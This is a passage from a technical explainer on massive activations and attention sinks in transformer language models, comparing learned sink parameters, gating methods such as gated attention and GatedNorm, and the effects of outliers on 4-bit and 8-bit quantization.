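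The second RMSNorm also changes every block's output on every token, including tokens without outliers. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, no entry of a normalized output can exceed 64 before the gain, so if the gains are 1, an entry can reach 520 only if at least nine blocks add to it with the same sign. The normalization also makes the updates on different tokens more equal in size, which may help training for reasons unrelated to outliers and could explain the better perplexity (9.8 compared with 10.1). Defenders of the middle claim could also argue that the extra normalization substitutes for massive activations, since it gives the model another way to control the size of its updates.

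Sandwich normalization also does not reliably prevent massive activations. Google's Gemma 3 models normalize both the inputs and the outputs of their blocks, yet Owen and colleagues note that the models' activations can exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format. An investigation they cite found that the output normalization itself produces these very large values. This is possible because the limit of $\sqrt d$ applies only before the normalization multiplies by its learned gain. Gemma-3-4B also depends heavily on its massive activations, since zeroing them raised its perplexity from 6.88 to 172.

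OLMo-2-7B is a better example of a released model without massive activations. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles is 5.76, compared with 7.14 for the older OLMo model, whose performance collapses when its massive activations are set to zero. The two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of removing massive activations, but OLMo-2-7B shows that a capable model can be trained without them.

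## Replacing outliers with learned parameters

Setting massive activations to zero ruins many trained models, but setting them to their average values does almost no harm. If an outlier acts as a constant, a model could store it in a parameter instead of producing it on a token. Researchers have tried this for attention sinks since 2023, and Qiu and colleagues extended the idea to residual sinks.

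### Extra entries in the softmax

The four main designs for attention all give each head an extra entry that competes with the real tokens for attention. Let $z_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}$ be the ordinary logit. The weights on real tokens and the head's output become

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{E_i+\sum_{m\le i}e^{z_{im}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j+\frac{E_i}{E_i+\sum_{m\le i}e^{z_{im}}}\,v'$$

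The designs differ only in the added term $E_i$ and the value $v'$ that goes with it.

| Design | Added term $E_i$ | Value $v'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sink token | $\exp(q_i\cdot k_*/\sqrt{d_h})$, with $k_*$ computed from the token's hidden state | Computed from the same hidden state |
| Learned key and value | $\exp(q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt{d_h})$, with $k'$ a parameter of the head | A parameter of the head |
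| Softmax-1 | $1$ | Zero |
| GPT-OSS | $e^{b}$, with $b$ a parameter of the head | Zero |

In every design, the extra entry scales the attention weights on the real tokens by the same factor, just as a sink on the first token does.

### Sink tokens and learned keys

A sink token is a learned embedding placed in front of every training text. Xiao and colleagues proposed it because StreamingLLM had to keep the first four tokens in its cache instead of just one. They suspected that several tokens served as attention sinks because the training texts had no consistent first token. Llama 2's training data included a start marker, but the developers inserted it before cutting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token.

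To test this, they trained three models with 160 million parameters and measured perplexity on a long book with a cache of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | No opening tokens kept | 1 kept | 2 kept | 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Softmax-1 | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The model with a sink token needs to keep only that token as a sink, and it did about as well as the standard model on seven benchmarks. But it depends on its sink far more than the standard model does, since its perplexity rises to 1,235 when the sink token leaves the cache. The learned parameter serves the same function as the outlier, and removing it does the same kind of damage.

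A sink token does not eliminate massive activations. Sun and colleagues (2024) trained three versions of GPT-2: a standard one, one with a sink token, and one with a learned key and value in every head. All three reached the same validation score, 3.04, which they report as perplexity but is almost certainly the loss. Massive activations disappeared only in the version with learned keys and values. Most of its attention went to the learned key, even in the first layer.

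Gu and colleagues found the same difference in their 60-million-parameter models.

| Added to attention | Sink rate on the addition | Sink rate on the first token | Massive activations | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | n/a | 18.18% | On the first token | 3.73 |
| Sink token | 74.12% | 0.00% | On the sink token | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value | 72.76% | 0.04% | None | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | None | 3.72 |

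All three additions attract about the same amount of attention, so the difference must come from how the model makes the sink's key. The model computes a sink token's key like any other token's, by passing the token's hidden state through RMSNorm and the head's key matrix, so the token still needs an extreme hidden state to stand out in every head. A key that the head learns directly doesn't depend on the residual stream. Massive activations vanish only when heads have such keys, which is some of the best evidence that these activations are mainly a way of producing sink keys.

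The learned key can be simple. Gu and colleagues found that it still absorbed a lot of attention when they let only a few of its dimensions vary, which fits the earlier finding that natural sink keys lie in a subspace of one or two dimensions. The value matters more. When all heads shared one learned key and value, the sink tended to move back to the first token, but sharing only the key had less effect. Massive activations also returned when the researchers fixed the value at a large size.

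### Adding one to the denominator

Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, proposed a simpler change that adds no parameters:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_1(z)_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{1+\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

If all $k$ logits become very negative together, ordinary softmax still gives each token a weight of $1/k$, while softmax-1 gives each a weight near zero. Miller had run no experiments but wrote that he was 99.44% sure switching to softmax-1 would fix the outliers that make models hard to compress.

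He was about half right. When Kaul and colleagues trained models with softmax-1, the first token no longer dominated attention, but its outliers only shrank. When Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 with softmax-1, massive activations remained. The streaming experiment also had mixed results. Xiao and colleagues treat the added 1 as a token with a key and value of zero, so the first column of their results presumably leaves it out, which would explain the perplexity of 29,214 there. On that reading, perplexity is 19.90 with the added 1 alone, and the model still needs a few real opening tokens to reach 18.01.

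A likely reason is that the extra entry's logit is fixed at zero. In the earlier example with 99 ordinary tokens, a single sink logit of 6.79 on the first token cuts the head's output to a tenth. With softmax-1, the head has to lower all 99 ordinary logits to −6.79 for the same reduction. Lowering them all at once requires a component that all the keys share, and it may be easier for a model to keep using an outlier.

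### GPT-OSS's learned sink logit

GPT-OSS removes this restriction by learning the extra logit, which OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes as a bias in each head's softmax denominator. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), the model appends the sink logit to the others, applies softmax, and discards the sink's share without rescaling the remaining weights. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so the sink logits account for 2,304 of its about 117 billion parameters.

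MIT Han Lab contrasts OpenAI's fixed sink logit with a sink token, which can attract some queries more than others, and calls the logit an escape valve that is the same for all tokens. However, the attention the sink receives still varies by query, because it also depends on the real tokens' logits. Adding 5 to every real token's logit changes nothing in ordinary softmax, but with a fixed sink logit it makes the head's output larger. A head can therefore still set the size of its output separately for each query.

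Qiu and colleagues found residual sinks in GPT-OSS, but no attention sinks or massive activations on real tokens. If they are right, changing softmax removes the attention sinks and massive activations, which depend on it, but leaves the residual sinks, which depend on RMSNorm.

But *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) contradicts the first half of this. It reports first-token sinks, especially in the middle layers, and massive activations in the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS. The sinks appear and disappear from layer to layer, probably because GPT-OSS alternates between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to the latest 128 tokens, where most queries can't attend to the first token.

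Qiu and colleagues averaged their attention maps over all layers, which would make sinks in alternate layers look weaker. Averaging would not hide very large activations, so it does not explain the disagreement about them. The texts may also have begun differently, which could matter because some Gemma models form massive activations only after a special start token. For now, it is safer to conclude that the learned logit weakens first-token sinks in GPT-OSS but may not remove them.

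*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests that the first token keeps its role because GPT-OSS's sink has no value vector and so can't supply a bias. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the small models with a learned key and a value of zero had no massive activations. The sink's lack of a key is a better candidate. In these experiments, massive activations disappeared when each head had a learned key, which lets the sink's logit depend on the query, but survived in GPT-2 when the logit was a constant.

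Context length may matter too. If every token has a logit of 0, cutting the output to a tenth requires a sink logit of about 7 with 128 tokens and about 14 with 131,072 tokens, the longest text GPT-OSS accepts. A single learned value therefore can't produce the same reduction for both a short text and a very long one.

The earlier experiments with softmax-1 and linear attention also support the claim, made above from GPT-OSS, that attention sinks and residual sinks have separate causes.

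### Registers in vision transformers

Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, have a similar remedy. Their massive activations fall on different patches in different images. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues added a few learned tokens, called registers, which made the attention maps smoother and improved performance. They thought the registers gathered information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing every register's hidden state, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, barely changed in four models (from 86.3% to 86.2% in one and not at all in the largest), so the registers don't need to carry anything specific to the image. In the largest model, all the massive activations were on one of the four registers, and that register also received most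 of the attention Sun and colleagues examined. Registers therefore resemble sink tokens, which move massive activations without removing them. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 that even untrained registers are enough, which suggests that the model mainly needs a spare token.

One result in the same study hints that residual sinks are separate in vision models too. A model that was trained to fill in missing parts of images, and that already had a spare token, showed no massive activations, but its dimension 927 had large values on every patch.

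### PreAffine: moving a residual sink into a scaling vector

For the residual stream, Qiu and colleagues add a learned vector $\lambda$ that multiplies the hidden state, dimension by dimension, before RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{PreAffineRMSNorm}(x)=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda\odot x)$$

They call this PreAffine. Unlike the ordinary gain, $\lambda$ acts before RMSNorm computes the divisor, so a large entry in $\lambda$ makes all the other dimensions smaller. In the earlier example with 2,048 dimensions, an outlier of 200 shrinks the ordinary values from 1 to 0.22. With an entry of 7.19 in $\lambda$, a value of only 27.8 in the residual stream has the same effect.

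In the 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention, PreAffine lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and the loss by 0.003, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With sigmoid GLU in the feed-forward blocks as well, the largest activation was 150, and the loss was no worse. In the 24.6-billion-parameter hybrid, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token, the largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988, and no single dimension stayed large across tokens. Instead, $\lambda$ multiplied dimension 1326 by 7.19. This is the case described earlier, in which the gain after normalization is only 0.06.

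The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 52.71 to 52.99 in this model and from 41.73 to 42.85 in a smaller one with 7.4 billion parameters. The larger model improved on six of the benchmarks and got worse on five, so PreAffine seems to do no harm, but there's little sign of a real benefit at that size.

These results show that a residual sink doesn't have to be large in the stream itself, but they are weaker evidence of what it is for. If you divided everything written to one dimension of a trained model by 10 and multiplied that dimension by 10 before every RMSNorm, the outputs would stay the same whether or not the dimension carried ordinary content. The better evidence for rescaling is that the model amplifies dimension 1326 before normalization and suppresses it afterwards, which would be a strange way to treat content.

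PreAffine is also only a partial counterpart of GPT-OSS's sink logit, because its learned vector amplifies a value that the residual stream still has to supply, and that value can vary between tokens. A closer counterpart would add a learned constant to the sum of squares inside RMSNorm, so that no dimension had to be large. Qiu and colleagues do not report trying this.

The outliers move into $\lambda$ only after some training. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model with PreAffine, they surged during the first 10% of training and then quickly faded. Qiu and colleagues suggest that $\lambda$ is too small at first to do the rescaling, so the model relies on large activations until certain entries of $\lambda$ have grown. This is plausible because Adam-type optimizers change each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. At a rate of 0.004, an entry that starts at 1 needs about 1,500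 steps to reach 7.19. An activation can grow much faster because thousands of weights contribute to it. The model without PreAffine also had an early surge, but its outliers declined only gradually as the learning rate fell.

Even late in training, large values still appear temporarily in $\lambda\odot x$, the input to RMSNorm, because RMSNorm can shrink the other dimensions only if some entry of its input is large. PreAffine therefore makes the residual stream smoother but leaves the outlier inside the normalization, which may be why the model loses more accuracy than its counterparts in 4-bit arithmetic.

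## Replacing outliers with gates

A gate rescales values directly by multiplying them by a number between 0 and 1. Unlike PreAffine and the learned softmax entries, it doesn't require a large value inside the softmax or RMSNorm. If outliers exist to rescale other values, models with gates should have little need for outliers.

### Gated attention

Bondarenko and colleagues had already used a gate to shrink outliers in BERT and OPT. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 versions of the idea in much larger models. Their best version changes each head's output $o_i$ to

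$$o_i'=\sigma(W_g\,\tilde x_i)\odot o_i$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the normalized hidden state that enters the attention block, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Every dimension of every head has its own gate value. A sigmoid input of about −2.2 cuts an output to a tenth at any text length, whereas a sink needs a higher logit in longer texts to do the same.

The researchers trained most versions as mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. Gating the queries, the keys or the block's final output barely helped, while gating the head outputs or the values helped much more. The activations in the table are the largest in each layer, averaged over layers.

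| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On head outputs, one per dimension | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On head outputs, one per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On head outputs, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
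| On head outputs, fixed after training | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On head outputs, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The best gate is nearly closed most of the time, with an average value of 0.116. This fits the no-op account, in which most heads have little to add at most tokens. When the gate can't fall below 0.5, the first token still receives almost as much attention as it does without a gate.

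A gate on the values also leaves a substantial sink. The gate depends on the token a head attends to, not on the query token, so it can't switch the head off at one query token and on at the next.

Gates also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate from 0.004 to 0.008 raised perplexity from 7.421 to 9.195 without gates, but only from 7.288 to 7.325 with them. In longer runs with larger batches, the ungated model diverged at a learning rate of 0.008, while the gated model did slightly better at 0.008 than at 0.0053.

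### Why a fixed gate is not enough

In their 2026 experiments, Sun and colleagues varied the information that sets the gate. They used their standard 7-billion-parameter model.

| What sets the gate | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Current hidden state, one gate per channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Current hidden state, one gate per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
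| Current hidden state, a single gate | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Fixed, one gate per channel | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
| Fixed, one gate per head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Fixed, a single gate | 44.3% | 1,797 | 10.2 |
| Position in the text | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| Token embedding | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

A fixed gate can permanently reduce a head's output, but the model could already do that by shrinking the head's output matrix. A sink is more useful because its factor $1-s$ changes from token to token. Sinks almost disappear only when each head has its own gate that can also change from token to token. Sun and colleagues conclude that a sink is an implicit gate that depends on the input, and the table supports this well.

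The boundary is less sharp than they suggest, though. They group the token-embedding gate with the static ones, but it lowers the sink rate as much as a single gate computed from the hidden state. The current token's identity is apparently enough information for part of the gating. The head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes, for example, could rely largely on such a gate.

A single gate computed from the hidden state cuts the largest massive activation to 316, while the token-embedding gate has the same sink rate but leaves the largest activation at 1,966.

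A gate also differs from a sink in that it depends only on the current token, whereas $1-s$ also depends on the keys of all the earlier tokens. A head that searches for a match can therefore use a sink to output almost nothing when it finds none. A gate could do this only if the current hidden state already indicated whether a match exists. This may be why a few sinks remain, but perplexity is no worse with per-head or per-channel gates, so the difference can't matter much in these models.

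### A spectral analysis

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, studied what the gate does to the sink's contribution. When many tokens attend to the same sink, their attention outputs share a component. Let $Y$ be the matrix with one token's output per row. If the values were random with equal variance $\sigma_V^2$ in all directions, the expected covariance between tokens would be

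$$\frac1d\,\mathbb{E}\big[YY^\top\big]=\sigma_V^2\sum_j a_j a_j^\top,$$

where $a_j$ is column $j$ of the attention map. A sink has an unusually long column, so it produces an unusually large eigenvalue, or spectral spike.

The equal-variance assumption is doubtful for sinks because their value vectors are usually short. Kim and colleagues checked it in a 1-billion-parameter model without gates. The leading component's alignment with the sink columns was 0.97 under the assumption and 0.64 with the model's actual value vectors. A random set of directions would score about 0.003, so the leading component does follow the sink, but less closely than the simple formula predicts.

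They then prove that a gate can only weaken a component of this kind. If $s_i$ is the strength of the component at token $i$, $u$ is its direction and $g_i$ is the gate vector, the gate multiplies the component's energy by

$$\alpha=\sum_i s_i^2\,\lVert g_i\odot u\rVert^2\le 1$$

The theorem applies to every component, whether or not it comes from a sink, so only measurements can show whether gates suppress sink components more than others. In the gated version of the 1-billion-parameter model, the gate left 4.7% of the energy in the components most aligned with sinks and 4.4% in those least aligned, so by this measure it suppressed both about equally.

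The gate suppresses sink-aligned directions more than others, but this difference appears only after standardizing every dimension. The gate then preserves 74.0% of the variance along the most sink-aligned directions and 94.5% along the least aligned. When the researchers replaced each token's gate values with their average, the figures rose to 95.7% and 99.0%, and most of the difference disappeared. Kim and colleagues conclude that the gate does more than shrink outputs uniformly.

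This is weak evidence against the rescaling account. The average seems to cover all heads, so it removes the differences between heads as well as the finer differences between dimensions. The model had also never trained with a single gate value. In models that did train with one gate per head, sinks nearly disappeared. The result shows that one scale per token is too coarse, as the single-gate model of Sun and colleagues also showed, but a separate scale for each head may still be enough.

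The backward pass is more informative. If $\delta_t$ is the gradient at the gated output of token $t$, the gradient for the value vector of token $s$ becomes

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t\ge s}A_{ts}\,(g_t\odot\delta_t)$$

In a gated model, every contribution passes through a gate that is usually almost closed. Kim and colleagues trained two models with the 410-million-parameter Pythia architecture, one with gates and one without. Gating reduced the first token's value gradient from 25.4 to 5.7 times the average for other tokens. It also reduced the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 320 to 67.

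Part of that drop must come from the weaker sink, because attention to the first token also fell, from 8.4% to 1.3%. To isolate the gate's direct effect, the researchers took a gated model, held its attention weights and incoming gradients fixed, and recomputed the value gradient without the gate. The gate made the first token's value gradient much smaller throughout the network.

Gates may therefore reduce massive activations in two ways, by making the sink unnecessary and by damping the gradients that Chen and colleagues linked to the activations' growth. The second way would explain why the model with gated values had a largest activation of only 125 even though it kept a substantial sink. The V-scale models of Chen and colleagues also kept their sinks but had much smaller activations.

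Gated models can still have recognizable sinks. In one test, Kim and colleagues inserted an end-of-text token three quarters of the way through a text. The token was the gated model's strongest sink in 99% of cases, though it drew only 8.6% of the attention, compared with 23.7% in the ungated model.

### GatedNorm

Gated attention leaves residual sinks in place. In 2026, Qiu and colleagues therefore added a gate to RMSNorm. With $y=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$, GatedNorm outputs

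$$y'=\sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big)\odot y$$

The first matrix reduces the $d$ dimensions to 16, and the second expands those 16 into one gate value for each of the original $d$ dimensions. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the gates add 3.7 million parameters, which is about 0.2% of the total, not 2% as the paper states.

The gates add proportionally more time than parameters, because they add many small operations. The paper reports a time overhead of about 5% for the 2-billion-parameter model. In a separate test on eight-layer models, the overhead was 8.1% at a width of 2,048, the same width as the 2-billion-parameter model, and 3.6% at 8,192. In the mixture-of-experts models, it was below 3%.

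| Model | Largest activation, without and with GatedNorm | Loss, without and with GatedNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Gated softmax attention | 2,800 and 430 | 1.957 and 1.951 |
| Gated softmax attention, sigmoid GLU | 800 and 280 | 1.955 and 1.948 |
| Linear attention | 510 and 110 | 1.933 and 1.929 |
| Hybrid, gated softmax attention | 1,100 and 780 | 1.921 and 1.918 |

GatedNorm reduces the largest activation in all four comparisons, though by much less in the hybrid. The improvements in loss are smaller than the typical difference of 0.012 between two identical runs in Verma's much shorter experiments. But loss is lower with GatedNorm in all four comparisons, which would happen one time in 16 if GatedNorm had no effect.

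Extra training might lower the loss by a similar amount. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training text of their standard model, its loss fell by about 0.06. At that rate, training for 5% to 8% longer would lower the loss by 0.004 to 0.007. This is a rough estimate from a different model, but it suggests that GatedNorm's gain at 2 billion parameters does little more than offset its overhead.

The results look better in larger models. In the hybrid with 24.6 billion parameters, the average over 11 benchmarks rose from 52.71 to 54.79, and ten of the scores improved. The score on MATH, a mathematics test, rose by 8.8 points, which accounts for about 38% of the total gain. Without MATH, the average gain is 1.4 points.

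The model with 7.4 billion parameters also gained 1.4 points on average, again with ten of 11 scores improving, but its MATH score rose by only 1.3. The smaller model's large jump on MATH may therefore be partly luck. PreAffine, which adds no gate, gained 1.1 points in the smaller model but only 0.3 in the larger one, so the evidence for gates in particular comes mainly from the larger model.

GatedNorm also prevented the early surge of outliers seen in the 24.6-billion-parameter model with PreAffine. A gate can start rescaling before any activation or parameter becomes large.

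The choice of gate function strongly affects training stability. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with tanh, swish or no function, the outliers fluctuated unstably during training. In versions with a single gate value for all dimensions, each of these replacements made training diverge. The researchers attribute the sigmoid's stability to its bounded range and fine control near zero.

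Tanh is bounded too, so boundedness can't be the whole explanation. Unlike the alternatives, the sigmoid is always positive, so it can't flip the sign of the hidden state. Initialization may also matter, because the sigmoid maps zero to 0.5 and the others map it to 0. If the gate's weights start small, as is usual, a sigmoid gate begins half open, while the others let almost nothing into the blocks.

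### DyT and sigmoid GLU with gates

If DyT and sigmoid GLU perform worse because they limit rescaling, gates should help them more than they help a standard model. Qiu and colleagues tested this with their 2-billion-parameter models.

Without gates, DyT trained only at a learning rate of 0.0005, with a loss of 2.216. With gated attention, it trained stably at the standard rate of 0.0043 and did best at 0.002, where its loss was 2.041. The corresponding RMSNorm model reached 1.957, which is 0.084 lower. Adding a gate after each DyT layer as well reduced the loss to 1.969, within 0.018 of the model with gated attention and GatedNorm.

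Some of this impressive recovery comes from the higher learning rate that the gates made possible. Training a gated DyT model at a learning rate of 0.0005 would show how much. Other groups had trained ungated DyT models with little or no loss in performance, so DyT doesn't always need gates.

The second gate restores an interaction between dimensions that DyT lacks. Each gate value depends on all the dimensions of the hidden state, so one dimension can again change the size of the others. The further drop in loss from 2.041 to 1.969, at the same learning rate, is the best evidence in these experiments that this interaction is useful in the residual stream.

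Sigmoid GLU needed only gated attention to reach a lower loss than SwiGLU. Its loss was 0.011 higher than SwiGLU's without gates, 0.002 lower with gated attention, and 0.003 lower with both gated attention and GatedNorm. The paper's text attributes both advantages to GatedNorm, but the model with the 0.002 advantage has only gated attention.

Gated attention leaves residual sinks in place, so if SwiGLU's original advantage was real, it probably came from producing the massive activations that attention sinks use. The experiment provides little evidence about residual sinks. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, though SwiGLU lost its lead in both gated comparisons.

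### Rescaling, nonlinearity or capacity

The 2025 experiments by Qiu and colleagues suggest that gates don't improve models merely by adding parameters. Adding 201 million parameters as extra query heads lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.953, and adding 400 million as extra experts lowered it to 5.964. Adding a single gate per head lowered it to 5.792 with only 1.6 million extra parameters. Gates also helped in smaller models, where the researchers narrowed the feed-forward blocks to keep the parameter count the same.

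Nonlinearity is a more serious alternative explanation. In ordinary attention, only a weighted average separates the value matrix from the output matrix, so for each head the two act as one matrix whose rank can't exceed the size of the head. A nonlinear function between them removes this limit. According to Qiu and colleagues, this explains why gates work on values and head outputs but not after the output matrix. The rescaling account also predicts that a gate after the output matrix will fail, because that matrix has already mixed the heads and the gate can't turn down just one of them.

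The best comparison is with a gate that can't fall below 0.5, so it can at most halve an output. It has the same parameters and the same kind of nonlinearity as the best gate. It achieved about 48% of the best gate's improvement in perplexity but barely changed the attention sink. Roughly half of the benefit therefore seems to depend on being able to reduce outputs to nearly zero.

However, the fixed gate shows that such percentages are unreliable. It achieved 41% of the improvement, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to nonlinearity. But multiplying by a fixed number is linear, so one could fold the gate into the output matrix without changing the model's predictions. The gain must therefore come from easier training or from chance. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, fixed gates brought no gain.

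The rescaling account has the most trouble explaining a result from a model without gates. When Qiu and colleagues applied RMSNorm to each head's output, perplexity fell to 5.847, about two thirds of the improvement from the best gate. RMSNorm undoes the effect of a sink whose value vector is zero. If the sink halves the head's output, RMSNorm doubles it again. A head could still use a sink with a non-zero value vector to output a nearly constant vector, but it could no longer use a sink to shrink its output toward zero.

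Li and colleagues made a similar change in smaller models. The loss was again lower, and sinks largely disappeared. Sinks therefore seem to exist for rescaling, since they fade when they can no longer rescale, but models can apparently do well without turning heads down in this way.

GatedNorm allows a similar separation in the residual stream. A single gate value, which can only rescale the hidden state, reduced residual sinks but barely improved performance. The better loss required a separate gate for each dimension, which can also change the hidden state's direction.

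Gates replace outliers because they can rescale, but they work better than outliers at least partly for other reasons, including finer control and more stable training. An improvement from adding gates therefore can't show that models need rescaling.

### Long contexts and current models

Gates have a clearer advantage on texts longer than those used in training. Qiu and colleagues trained gated and ungated models with a context length of 32,000 tokens, then extended it to 128,000 with YaRN, which changes how a model encodes positions. They tested both on RULER, a benchmark of finding and combining information in long texts.

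| Text length | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens, before the extension | 79.50 | 79.77 |
| 4,000 tokens, after the extension | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 32,000 tokens, after the extension | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 tokens, after the extension | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 tokens, after the extension | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before the extension, the two models scored almost the same, so the sink did no obvious harm at the lengths used in training. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt poorly when the position encoding changes without further training, while gates don't depend on that encoding. The ungated model lost 41.56 points on texts of 32,000 tokens, which it had handled well before the extension, so the main cause is probably the change in position encoding rather than the texts' length.

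Some of the largest open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, use gated attention. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention in the other 69.

In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) wanted to know whether the benefits of gates last at that length. They trained models with about 1 million parameters on texts of 96 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 768 tokens, far short of the million in the title.

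Gates lowered average attention to the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%, but this drop is within the variation between three ungated runs, which ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gates were also still mostly open after 1,500 training steps, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the 15-billion-parameter model. But the largest activation, averaged over layers, fell by about half, from 74.9 to 36.2.

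Changing the training task gave a more informative result. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the ungated model only on the final answer to each question, instead of on every token, attention to the first token fell to 4.9%. This fits the no-op account, because a head that adds irrelevant values does no harm at positions where the model's prediction doesn't count toward the training loss. But the models had hardly learned to find the answers. They were right about a third of the time, and picking a candidate answer from the text at random would have been right a quarter of the time.

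The researchers have published a plan for measuring the sink in Kimi K3, but no results. They will test seven lengths between 4,000 and 1 million tokens, and will consider the sink problem fixed if average attention to the first token stays below 5% at every length. They will measure only the 24 gated layers, because linear attention has no attention weights.

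## What outliers cost in low-precision arithmetic

Outliers and gates can both rescale a model's other values, but outliers must be large to do so, and number formats with few bits represent a mix of large and small values poorly. Engineers want these formats because they save memory and time. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit numbers two to three times as fast as 8-bit ones.

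### One large value on a 4-bit grid

Quantization replaces each number with a small whole number times a scale that many numbers share. In a simple 4-bit version, the whole numbers run from −7 to 7. If the largest value in a vector is 100, the scale is about 14.3, and every entry smaller in size than about 7.1 rounds to zero. If all the other entries have size 1, only the outlier remains. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127. An outlier of 100 then gives a scale of 0.79, which is crude but usable for entries of size 1, while an outlier of 1,000 gives a scale of 7.9, which rounds them to zero.

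The usual remedy is a separate scale for each small block of values. In a vector of 4,096 entries with blocks of 16, the 15 values that share a block with an outlier of 100 are lost, but the other 4,080 keep their precision. NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, gives each block of 16 its own 8-bit scale, which adds half a bit per value, and gives the whole tensor one more scale. Before scaling, the available sizes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, which are closer together near zero. In a block with a maximum of 100, the smallest nonzero size is still about 8.3, which is too coarse for the outlier's neighbours.

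Most low-precision multiplications take their input from RMSNorm, after the gains are applied, rather than directly from the residual stream. In the earlier example with 2,048 dimensions, an outlier of 200 with a gain of 0.004 leaves RMSNorm at 0.18, slightly below the ordinary values at 0.22. A residual sink like this causes almost no loss of precision at that point. With a gain of 1, it would leave RMSNorm at 44, 200 times the ordinary values.

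### Scaling by token, by channel and by rotation

Massive activations and residual sinks need different remedies because of how matrix multiplication works. If $x_{ti}$ is dimension $i$ of token $t$, the output is

$$y_{tk}=\sum_i x_{ti}\,w_{ik}$$

When each token has its own scale, that scale is the same in every term of the dot product, so the chip can multiply in 4 bits and apply the scale afterwards. This doesn't work when each dimension has its own scale, because the scale then differs from term to term.

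Scaling per token therefore works well for massive activations, because the first token gets its own coarse grid and the other tokens keep fine ones. The first token's small values round to zero, but this does little harm, since RMSNorm has already made them negligible and the sink's key depends mainly on the large values.

Per-token scaling doesn't help with a dimension that is large on every token, because every token then needs a coarse grid. SmoothQuant, a 2022 method, divides each dimension of the activations by a factor $s_i$ and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor:

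$$x_{ti}\,w_{ik}=\frac{x_{ti}}{s_i}\cdot s_i\,w_{ik}$$

If a dimension has activations of 100 and weights of 0.1, dividing the activations by 10 and multiplying the weights by 10 gives 10 and 1. The product is the same, but the weights now have an outlier, so the factor has to be a compromise between shrinking the activations and enlarging the weights.

Rotation instead spreads the outlier across many dimensions. Multiplying the activations by a rotation matrix and the weights by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. A suitable rotation of all 4,096 dimensions turns a single value of 100 into 4,096 contributions of about 1.6. A rotation within a block of 16 only reduces it to sixteen contributions of 25. A simple 4-bit grid that covers 25 has steps of about 3.6, which are too coarse for the entries of size 1.

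### What a fixed scale does to massive activations

Chen and colleagues compared per-token scales with a single fixed scale in their two 1-billion-parameter models, using 8 bits for weights and activations. One was a standard model, and the other used V-scale, which shrinks massive activations by weakening the gradients through short value vectors. The table gives accuracy at finding facts hidden in texts of 2,048 tokens.

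| Activation format | One fact, without and with V-scale | One fact, harder test | One of several facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 98.0% and 97.8% | 85.5% and 95.6% | 65.0% and 71.6% |
| 8-bit, one scale per token | 96.0% and 96.3% | 77.0% and 91.4% | 63.4% and 66.9% |
| 8-bit, one fixed scale | 1.5% and 79.4% | 0.0% and 75.3% | 2.8% and 56.0% |
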